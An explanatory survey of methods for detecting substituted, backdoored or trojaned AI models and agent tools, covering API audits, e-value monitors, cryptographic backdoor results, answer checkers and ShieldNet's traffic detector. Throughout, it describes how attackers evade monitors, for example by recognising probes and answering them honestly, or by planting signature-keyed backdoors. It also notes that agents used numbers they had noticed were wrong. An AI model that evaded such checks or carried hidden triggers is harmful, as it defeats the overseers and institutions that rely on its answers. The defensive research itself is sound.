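In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes to a model at a median rate of 77.4%. These changes included watermarking, which alters word choices so that the provider can recognise its text later, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 endpoints, which are addresses where companies offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of the models Meta had released. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model. The test couldn't show whether the cause was quantisation, a programming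 error or something else.

The method sends the same prompt repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that avoids this repetition. They send 100 ordinary user prompts once each and generate 100 answers to every prompt with their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how unlikely their copy is to produce its tokens, then find where the provider's answer ranks among the 100. If the provider runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest, whereas ranks that bunch together show that the models differ.

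Zhu and colleagues measured the detection rate as the share of substituted answers rose from none to all, and averaged it over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for strong quantisation (4 bits per number), and 0.05 to 0.13 for milder quantisation (8 bits). The tester also needs a copy of the genuine model, so the test cannot be used on models whose owners keep them private.

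### Checking every hour

A p-value is designed for a single test, but an institution that wants to catch a compromise early has to test repeatedly. If it tested an unchanged tool every hour at the 5% level and the results were independent, it would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day (1 − 0.95²⁴). *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated a procedure that companies commonly use to monitor AI models, which repeats a test on the latest scores whenever a new score arrives. The procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

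A stricter limit would help, but to set it the tester would have to know in advance how many tests to allow for. With e-values, the tester doesn't need to know this. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like a bet against the claim that the tool is unchanged, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes everything on each round, so each e-value multiplies the tester's money. If the tool is unchanged, the tester can't expect to make a profit, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

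*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) bases its alarm on a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the tool is unchanged, then

P(the product of the e-values ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the product reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the life of the monitor, however often the tester checks.

The payee service shows how this works. Suppose again that a sound service misses one known-bad account in 100, and that the compromised one misses one in eleven. For each probe, the bank can use the ratio of the two probabilities as its e-value:

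- if the service misses the account, (1/11) ÷ (1/100) = 9.09
- if the service flags the account, (10/11) ÷ (99/100) = 0.918

For a sound service, the average is 0.01 × 9.09 + 0.99 × 0.918 = 1, as the definition requires. A single miss raises the product from 1 to about 9, which isn't enough for an alarm. If the service then gives ten correct answers and misses again, the product reaches 35 and triggers the alarm. With the compromised service, this rule has about an even chance of raising the alarm within 18 probes and an 81% chance within 45. An alarm at the first miss would be faster, but it would also go off on 27% of days with a sound service. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the balance between false alarms and delay the central choice in any such monitor.

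The monitor is slower to detect a change after the service has worked correctly for a long time. After 100 correct answers in a row, the running product has fallen to about 0.0002, and the service would have to miss six accounts in quick succession to set off the alarm. The bank can start a new running product at intervals, but each one has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

Multiplying e-values also requires some independence between them. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the product of independent e-values is an e-value, and that the average of any two e-values, independent or not, is also an e-value. Repeated comparisons with one small baseline aren't independent, because an unrepresentative baseline makes every later sample look a little different from it. A larger baseline reduces the problem.

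E-values can also extend known-answer tests to tasks that have no single correct answer. Li used them to monitor AI models that grade the work of other AI systems. The tester has the model grade the same set of human-graded items at regular intervals. Because the items and the human grades never change, only a change in the model can move its grades closer to the human ones or further away. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs.

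### Monitoring hosted models over time

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that combines these steps. It sends a model 800 very short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, these lists form a fingerprint of the model's behaviour. Every few hours, the monitor takes a new fingerprint, measures its distance from the baseline and computes a permutation p-value. It then uses e-value methods to combine the evidence from all fingerprints since the baseline. When the evidence passes a limit, the monitor records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

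The researchers tested the monitor on models they ran themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They switched to another model family, upgraded the version, changed the software that ran the model, and quantised the model. The monitor detected each of these changes at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. No single comparison was enough to reveal so small a change, so the monitor relied on evidence accumulated over many comparisons.

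Sending 800 requests every few hours becomes expensive for an institution that uses many models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by using more sensitive prompts. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token. For some prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding errors decide between them, and the model's output varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then always outputs the same token. The researchers call these prompts border inputs and their method B3IT.

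Border inputs are found by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The baseline consists of 50 answers to each chosen prompt. A later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts, or 15 requests in all.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine small models that they had altered slightly, for example by further training. Given a changed and an unchanged model picked at random, B3IT gives the changed one the higher score about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hourly checks at this accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best earlier method that also needed only the model's answers reached 88% and would cost $67 a year.

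Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Public notices may also at least partly explain two of the other changes.

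The methods differ in cost and also in what they use as the standard for a sound model:

| Method | Requests per check | Compares the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | A trusted copy, or the endpoint's own earlier answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | A trusted copy that the tester runs |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Stored answers from a trusted provider |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 | The endpoint's own earlier answers |
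| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | The endpoint's own earlier answers |

A tester can compare any tool's answers with its earlier ones, even if the tool exists in only one place, but this can't reveal a substitution that began before the tester's first request. Comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy can reveal one, but some tools have no such copy. For example, no bank has a trusted copy of the database behind a company's payee-checking service.

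### When the change is honest

All of these methods detect change, but most changes to tools are legitimate. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the tools in its sample of MCP servers by the time they released the latest versions. A tool's answers can also change while its version stays the same. Chen and colleagues installed 16 published servers at exact versions and replayed a set of probes eleven times over eleven weeks. The answers from seven of the 59 tools changed by more than their normal variation.

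None of the seven changes was evidence of an attack. Three came from weather tools, whose output changed with the weather. One came from a tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, whose suggestions gradually became entirely different. The other three came from tools that worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation fetched a newer version of a library they depended on. At this rate, an institution with 200 tools would have to investigate about two changes a week.

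The outputs of hosted models also vary without anyone intending it. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other users' requests the server is processing. A small difference can change one token, and every later token depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

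These effects appear in commercial monitoring too. When Stability Monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A month earlier, among the companies offering one Kimi model, DeepInfra set off an alarm with nearly every fingerprint, while Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none. Such a monitor would be unlikely to expose an attacker who took over a service as unstable as DeepInfra's, because users would already be ignoring the alarms.

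A tester can reduce false alarms by building the baseline from many honest set-ups instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend collecting answers from every combination of hardware and software that the tester considers acceptable, and raising an alarm only for results outside that range. However, a small malicious change may fall within the wider range and go undetected.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this loss. They widened the baseline to include 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per test, with different temperatures, default instructions and other settings that providers rarely document. They then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With the wider baseline and 200 requests, their adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues never detected the substitution.

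Mei and colleagues' method recovers much of the lost sensitivity. A legitimate change of setting, such as a different temperature, makes all of a model's answers a little more or less predictable, whereas a substitute model produces some answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. The method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, which removes most of the general shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations from what the genuine model would be expected to write. The method reports a change if, for every legitimate configuration, this count is higher than in 95% of samples from the genuine model.

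On 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It did worst when the substitute was an older version of the same model giving long answers, which it almost never detected. The results depend on how well the tester anticipates honest behaviour. When the researchers left out the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, the false-positive rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one test.

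Other researchers look for features that honest changes affect less. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls in set situations, because comparing its text can wrongly flag an honest provider. It detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that detects a different model but is hardly affected by a change in temperature. Such a test helps a customer check whether a provider is delivering the right model, but it is less useful against an attacker who keeps the model and changes something else, such as its instructions.

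### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Even the company that runs a model can miss small changes in it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

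Software changes on 25 and 26 August caused two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and corrected the routing on 4 September. Its evaluations hadn't shown the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

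An outside tester would also have had trouble detecting the error. At a rate of 0.8%, a check of 250 requests would have included two misrouted ones on average, and two slightly worse answers would hardly affect the overall comparison. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some users were therefore badly affected and others not at all, and a tester with one account could easily have been unaffected. An attacker who altered only a small share of answers would be hard to detect for the same reasons.

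### Explaining an alarm and renewing the baseline

If a vendor announces an update, its customers can expect the alarm, run their known-answer tests on the new version and then record a new baseline. An unannounced change deserves more attention, but Chauvin and colleagues' unexplained detections suggest that many honest changes come without notice.

Stability Monitor renews its baseline automatically after every alarm, which suits its purpose of recording how often a service changes. For an institution worried about compromise, automatic renewal is dangerous, because a compromised tool would raise one alarm and then count as normal. The institution should keep the old baseline until somebody has explained the change. Meanwhile, it has to decide whether to keep using the tool. If it stops after every unexplained change, it will often lose a sound service.

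*MCPShield* tries to separate malicious changes from harmless ones by having an AI model compare a tool's recent behaviour with an earlier period and rate the difference from 1 to 5. It instructs the model not to treat change alone as malicious and to reserve high ratings for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, such as reading sensitive files. This should reduce alarms about harmless updates. It would not help much with check_payee, whose false clearances fit its description and have no visible side effects.

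### Tests against attackers

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on commercial and accidental changes, such as a switch to a cheaper model, a new version or different hardware. These changes usually affect a tool's answers in general, so almost any probe could detect them. Zhu and colleagues also tested hidden instructions and training on harmful material, which are closer to an attack. But they did not test an attacker who knew their method and could, for example, make the tool answer normally on the prompts most likely to reveal the change.

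An attacker can also try to recognise the probes. Miao and colleagues warn that a provider could inspect incoming requests and send any suspected test to the genuine model. A fixed set of 800 short prompts sent every few hours is easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues therefore draw their probes secretly from a larger bank. They found that an attacker who knew a fixed set of probes could pass any number of them, while with secret random draws, each additional probe made detection more likely. But an attacker can learn the probes as they are used. When Chen and colleagues protected an agent, they sent the whole bank at every check, and they note that this does not cover an attacker who watches the probes and adapts.

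They also ran 14,080 trials against imitation tools, some of which an AI model had written after learning how the method works. The method never chose an imitation over the original. However, the original was available in these trials and matched its own stored answers perfectly, so no imitation could match them better. An institution whose only payee-checking service has been taken over has no original to choose. Chen and colleagues' results for a single altered tool are closer to that situation. A replacement that gave wrong answers to only one input in twenty passed the standard check on 14 of 22 local tools, even though the check used every stored probe.

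## Which falsified outputs escape a baseline, and can answers be checked one by one?

A probe reveals tampering only if the tool falsifies its answer to that probe. If a tool falsifies a share q of its answers at random, at least one of n probes gets a false answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for known-answer tests. The number of probes needed grows quickly as q falls. The table uses 800 probes because Stability Monitor sends that many for each fingerprint.

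| Share of answers falsified | Chance that 800 probes meet one | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.97% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | about 300,000 |

If one answer in 10,000 is false, a bank that checks 2,000 payees a day would receive a false answer about every five days. A test of 800 probes would probably miss the problem. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one false answer, the bank would need 30,000 probes whose correct answers it already knows, which is as many payees as it checks in fifteen days.

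Even if all 800 answers are correct, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the tool falsifies less than about 0.37% of its answers. At 2,000 calls a day, the tool could still give as many as seven false answers a day, more than the four in the invented attack on check_payee.

Sending the same probes again helps if the tool decides at random which calls to falsify. A bank can then send the same 800 probes every day and reach a total of 30,000 in 38 days. If the tool falsifies its answers only about certain accounts, an account that got a correct answer on Monday will get one on Tuesday too, so the bank learns more only by probing new accounts.

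### Answers falsified for chosen inputs

In the attack on check_payee, the tool gives false answers only for accounts the attacker has chosen. Suppose account numbers have fourteen digits and the attacker wants one of them cleared. A tester who tried 30,000 numbers at random would have about one chance in three billion of including it. Comparing the overall distribution of answers doesn't help either, because one extra clearance hardly changes it.

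A tool may also recognise probes from their content or from earlier requests and answer them correctly. Zhu and colleagues guard against this with probes that look like ordinary traffic. Such probes are harder to find for a payee check than for a chatbot, because the checking service often has data on a bank's known-bad accounts too.

The bank can avoid the problem by investigating a random sample of real answers, chosen after they arrive so that the service can't treat those calls differently. But the sample still has to be large. If one answer in 10,000 is false and the bank investigates 200 of its 2,000 answers a day, it will find a false one about once every 50 days.

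### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better probes would not help detect some compromised models. They studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key change a model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept aside and finds it accurate. The company can still sell applicants a small change to their application, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

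The researchers showed that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor reacts only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which can't be created without the secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key, which rules out trying every possible key.

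The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing inputs that activate it doesn't help anyone without the key create new ones. A bank that traced one bad loan to the backdoor could not use that loan's application to find the others.

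This result applies to black-box tests, in which the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a hosted tool. For two simple kinds of neural network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable when the tester has the training data and every number inside the model. The trainer only needs to tamper with the random numbers used in training. These proofs rely on more specific assumptions about hard mathematical problems, and the researchers left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks receive.

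The theorem also covers only tests by someone who doesn't have the key, and this limit helps the defender. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the bank receives the false answer, and anyone who learns the truth about that applicant can see that it was wrong.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common way of planting a backdoor can't achieve this level of secrecy. The attacker adds examples to a model's training data, and the model learns the trigger only from how those examples are labelled. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training procedure, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

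Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a secret key chosen to make learning hard.

The result could help an institution that runs a model itself and has collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident. It is little help to someone who calls a hosted tool and has neither the model nor the examples. Kaneko also excludes systems in which an outside service decides whether the trigger is present.

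### Testing beforehand and watching in use

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which someone secretly replaces a program that is supposed to follow a public specification. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) considered a substitute encryption program whose messages still decrypt normally but also reveal the user's key to the attacker.

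Such attacks provably succeed against common encryption schemes that use fresh random numbers and keep no record between messages. Users can't detect the attack even if they test the program with their own keys, because many random values are valid and the output doesn't reveal how the program chose one. Schemes without random choices can resist if each message has exactly one valid encrypted form at each point in the exchange. The substituted program then has to produce that form, so it can't hide information there.

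Agents' tools also differ in how many acceptable answers they can give. Two numbers have only one correct product, so an attacker can't change that answer without making it wrong. But a summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, and search results can be put in many acceptable orders, so an attacker can influence either without giving a plainly wrong answer.

The guarantee for schemes with one valid form assumes that the replaced program never produces a message that fails to decrypt. An attacker could break this assumption with a program that misbehaves on just one secret input. If that input is a random 128-bit string, a tester who tries q inputs finds it with probability at most q ÷ 2¹²⁸, which is negligible for any number of tries a computer could make.

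Cryptographers call the tester in these models a watchdog. An offline watchdog tests the program once, before anyone relies on it. It can show that the program follows its specification on nearly all inputs of the kind it samples, but it can't rule out a single secret exception. An online watchdog also reads the messages that the program handles in real use, which will include the exception if the attacker uses it.

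Monitoring a tool throughout its use is demanding, so researchers have looked for designs that don't require it. In *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite*, Chow, Russell and colleagues constructed digital signatures that remain secure after one-time testing alone, whereas most earlier schemes needed a watchdog that collected all the messages. This approach relies on redesigning the signature scheme around the weakness, and the customer of a payee-checking company can't redesign the company's service.

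However, the customer can act as an online watchdog, because it can log every call. The bank's log contains all four false clearances each day, so the bank does not need to guess the trigger, but it must still recognise which answers are false. A cryptographic watchdog can work out the correct output from a specification, and the bank has nothing equivalent for a stranger's account.

### Probing an unfamiliar tool

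An agent that finds a new tool can try it a few times before relying on it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, tested whether this helps when the tool mostly behaves well during the trial. They built 1,970 test episodes from existing collections of agent tasks. In each, the agent makes three trial calls to collect a normal response, check whether identifiers and checksums are consistent, and run a further consistency test in an isolated environment. It then proposes a final call.

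The malicious tools have the same interface as the safe ones. They do harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as a particular combination of settings with the safety options switched off. A detector receives the results of the trial calls and the proposed final call, then decides whether to allow that call.

| Detector | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
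| Trained detector based on Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Trained detector based on Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| The Llama detector, seeing only the trial calls | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| The Llama detector, seeing only the final call | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 without special training | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Three existing safeguards designed for other attacks | 100% | 0% |

The Llama detector needed both kinds of evidence. With the final call alone, it could block harmful calls only by rejecting nearly everything.

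The trial calls helped partly because the malicious tools gave some signs of trouble. In one example from Yan and colleagues, two of the three trial calls reported a changed checksum before the harmful call. A tool that answered every trial call correctly would give no such warning. The researchers also note that their episodes are constructed and do not include attackers who adapt to the detector.

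More trial calls helped in a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and 170 episodes. After one or two trial calls, the model allowed every final call. After three, it blocked 56% of the harmful final calls and 29% of the safe ones. The scores reported for six trial calls imply that it blocked about 89% of the harmful calls and 27% of the safe ones.

These detectors would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Even with the Mistral detector's error rates, only about one alarm in 53 would be correct if one call in 1,000 were harmful. On tasks with unfamiliar kinds of tools, the trained detector rejected 25.5% of safe calls.

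### Checking the answer itself

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Solving a large set of equations takes a lot of work, but anyone can check a solution by substituting it back into the equations. The caller can then verify the answer without having to decide whether the tool is trustworthy.

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a general theory. A checker receives an input x and can call the program under test, on x and on other inputs. It must meet two conditions, where k is a number that the user chooses:

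- if the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer to x with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ
- if the program's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The checker should also do less work than a program that solves the problem from scratch. If the program answers x correctly but makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may either accept or reject.

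The second condition holds for every input, including one the attacker chose. A rare trigger therefore gives the attacker no advantage, because the check runs on the same call that returns the false answer.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A well-known example comes from the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose that an agent asks a tool to multiply two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and the tool returns C. The usual method of multiplying them takes about n³ multiplications. To check the result, the caller chooses a random list r of n zeros and ones, then computes

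A × (B × r) and C × r.

If C is correct, the two results are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² multiplications, so the check needs about 3n². When n is 1,000, this is 3 million instead of a billion.

To see how the check catches an error, take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the tool returns 51 in the last place. There are four possible lists:

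| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The check finds the error for two of the four lists, and it does at least this well for a wrong answer of any size. Let D = A × B − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of D × r equals that entry times rⱼ, plus a sum that doesn't depend on rⱼ. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one of the two choices for rⱼ can make the total zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

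If the caller repeats the check with k independent lists, a wrong product passes every check with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty repetitions reduce this to less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, they take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of computing the product.

The attacker must not know the lists before the tool answers, because an attacker who knew them could construct a wrong product that passes. The caller should run the check outside the tool. If an agent used a compromised code runner to check that code runner's own results, the attacker would control both the results and the check. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should make the final decision, since agents in the experiments on false tool results often noticed a wrong number and used it anyway.

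With whole numbers, the check never rejects a correct product, so every alarm is right, however rare compromised tools are. With rounded decimals, the caller has to allow small differences, so an attacker can introduce errors smaller than the allowance.

### Getting a correct answer from a faulty tool

Sometimes a caller can even correct a tool's errors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors. It uses the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs.

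To add x and y, the caller chooses a random number u and asks for x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two results, in which u cancels out. For example, the caller could compute 37 + 45 modulo 100 with u = 80. The first two results are 17 and 65, and their sum is 82.

All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The caller repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1%, and more rounds reduce it further. Falsifying the answer to 37 + 45 in particular hardly affects the result, because the caller almost never asks that question directly.

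The method works because the answers to different additions are related in a known way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct outputs are close to certain mathematical functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Their results hold whether or not the model is honest, but applying them requires knowing what kind of function describes the correct answers. They guarantee that the repaired model is accurate on average, though not necessarily correct on every input, and that it gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor.

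One of their examples closely resembles the attack on check_payee. A tax authority buys a model for detecting fraudulent tax returns, and the seller has hidden in it a list of people whose returns always pass. Their method could remove the effect of that list if fraud followed one of the suitable mathematical patterns. It wouldn't work for a payee check, because the status of one bank account can't be calculated from the status of others.

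### Which tools have cheap checks

A tool may give some answers that are easy to check and others that aren't, depending on what the agent asks.

| Answer | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to equations | Put the solution back into the equations | Whether there are other solutions |
| A formal mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question |
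| A delivery route | Confirm that the roads connect and add up the distance | Whether a shorter route exists |
| A record signed by a public register | Verify the register's signature and the date | Whether the tool left out a later record |
| A web search result | Open the page and compare it with the result | Whether the tool left out better pages |
| A summary of a long document | Look up quoted passages | Whether the summary omits or distorts something important |
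| A risk score or a payee clearance | None in most cases | Whether the answer is true |

Computation and proofs have the best checks because the answer contains everything the caller needs to verify it. This lets the caller check a code runner's answers to many mathematical tasks. For an arbitrary program, though, the caller may have no better check than running it again on another machine.

Checking a record's signature, like checking software's, establishes only who issued it, and the caller still has to trust the issuer. A compromised tool that only relays a signed record can't change it without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold the record or send an old one.

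Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. If check_payee flags an account, it can attach a police report or a court order for the bank to examine. An answer of "no concerns" means the service found nothing, so it has no document to attach. The attacker in the example needs only false "no concerns" answers.

No check in the table reveals a hidden action, such as copying both matrices to an attacker.

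### Asking a second tool

If an answer can't be checked easily, the institution can ask another tool the same question. Suppose a bank adds a second payee-checking service and holds every payment on which the two disagree. When neither service is compromised, they disagree on 1% of payees, or 20 a day, because their databases differ. An attacker then takes over the first service and makes it clear four bad payees a day that the second still flags. The bank now holds 24 payments a day, including all four of the attacker's.

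The bank may not notice at first that a service has been compromised, because the number of disagreements varies from day to day. But over thirty days the total would rise from about 600 to about 720, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If the attacker cleared only one payee every five days, the total would rise by just six and the bank would probably see nothing unusual, though it would still hold those payments.

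To get this protection, the bank has to pay a second company, wait for a second answer and investigate 20 honest disagreements a day. It also has to send its customers' payment details to that company, whose tool could be compromised too. With only two services, the bank can't tell from a disagreement which one is wrong. A third would allow a majority vote, at further expense.

A vote or comparison helps only if the attacker does not control both answers. Suppose each service has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. Now suppose half of each service's risk comes from a fraud database that both buy from the same supplier. A single attack on the supplier affects both services, so the chance rises to about 0.5%, fifty times as high. The services would also give the same false answer about the same account, so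 the bank would see them agree.

Two MCP servers with different names may forward requests to the same hosted service or depend on the same software package, and this can be hard to see from outside. An institution can also run its own copy of a public AI model, as Zhu and colleagues do in their test. This protects against a provider that changes the model, but not against a backdoor in the published version, because both copies would contain it.

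A bank can ask its suppliers where their data come from and look for mistakes they share. If two sound services each miss 1% of known-bad accounts independently, both should miss only one such account in 10,000. In a test with 1,000 known-bad accounts, the bank would expect no shared misses. If it found five, the services would probably have a common source, though some accounts may be hard for any service to recognise.

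## What do network traffic and call records reveal that a tool's outputs do not?

Asking a second tool can expose a false answer but not a trojaned tool, because a trojaned tool gives the same answers as the original. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a tool called get_current_time. When a user asks for the time in Kolkata, the tool exchanges dozens of messages with a device on the local network and copies the device's configuration, then returns the right time.

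The answer contains no sign of this, but the messages crossed the network of the machine that ran the tool. Yuan and colleagues built ShieldNet, a detector that looks for such traffic. The results below come from the December 2026 version of their paper.

### A benchmark of trojaned tools

The researchers needed many tools whose hidden actions they knew to test the detector. They collected 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools and chose 29 attacks that produce network traffic from MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Some of these attacks search the local network for other machines, some send out stolen data in small pieces, and some hide an attacker's commands in ordinary web traffic.

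An AI coding agent inserted the attacks into the tools' code without changing their descriptions or answers. This produced 25,980 cases, about 95% of them trojaned. To confirm that an attack worked, the researchers added a recognisable signal to it, then removed the signal before recording the traffic for the benchmark. For each case, they picked the attacker's and victim's addresses at random from a range that uncompromised tools also contacted, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising an address.

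The detector trained on 30 of the servers, and the researchers tested it on the other 109.

### How ShieldNet turns traffic into a verdict

ShieldNet runs on the same machine as the agent and its local tools. Most web traffic is encrypted, so ShieldNet sends it through a proxy, a program that sits between the machine and the internet. The machine accepts the proxy's certificate, which lets the proxy decrypt each message, record it and pass it on. ShieldNet also blocks QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, because some applications would otherwise use it to bypass the proxy.

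At the same time, ShieldNet captures the raw packets, the small units in which data cross a network. These include traffic that never passes through the proxy, such as the messages that get_current_time sends to the network device.

It then converts both recordings into one chronological list of events. A typical line gives the time, the two addresses, the protocol and a short summary, such as a request for a website's address. The list for the get_current_time call begins with the user's question, continues with the messages to the device, and ends with the agent's reply about the time.

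Finally, a small language model reads the list and outputs either "benign" or the name of an attack. The researchers trained this model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on labelled lists. It takes about a second per list on one graphics processor, and the whole process makes a normal interaction 21% longer. Since the model runs locally, the decrypted traffic doesn't have to leave the machine.

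Without decryption, ShieldNet wrongly flagged 89.7% of sound tools, because the agent's ordinary encrypted requests looked the same as encrypted transfers of stolen data.

### Detection rates and a misleading score

Yuan and colleagues compared ShieldNet with scanners that read tool descriptions, AI models that judge a tool's inputs and outputs, conventional network monitors, and leading AI models that read the same traffic as ShieldNet. The table shows some of the per-tool results, which count a tool as flagged if the detector raises an alarm on any of its runs.

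| Detector | What it reads | Trojaned tools flagged | Sound tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Descriptions | 1% | 4.5% | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 | Inputs and outputs | 3% | 2.1% | 0.050 |
| Suricata | Traffic | 3% | 0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Traffic | 81% | 28.4% | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Traffic | 82% | 26.5% | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet | Traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

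F1 is a common summary score that combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate).

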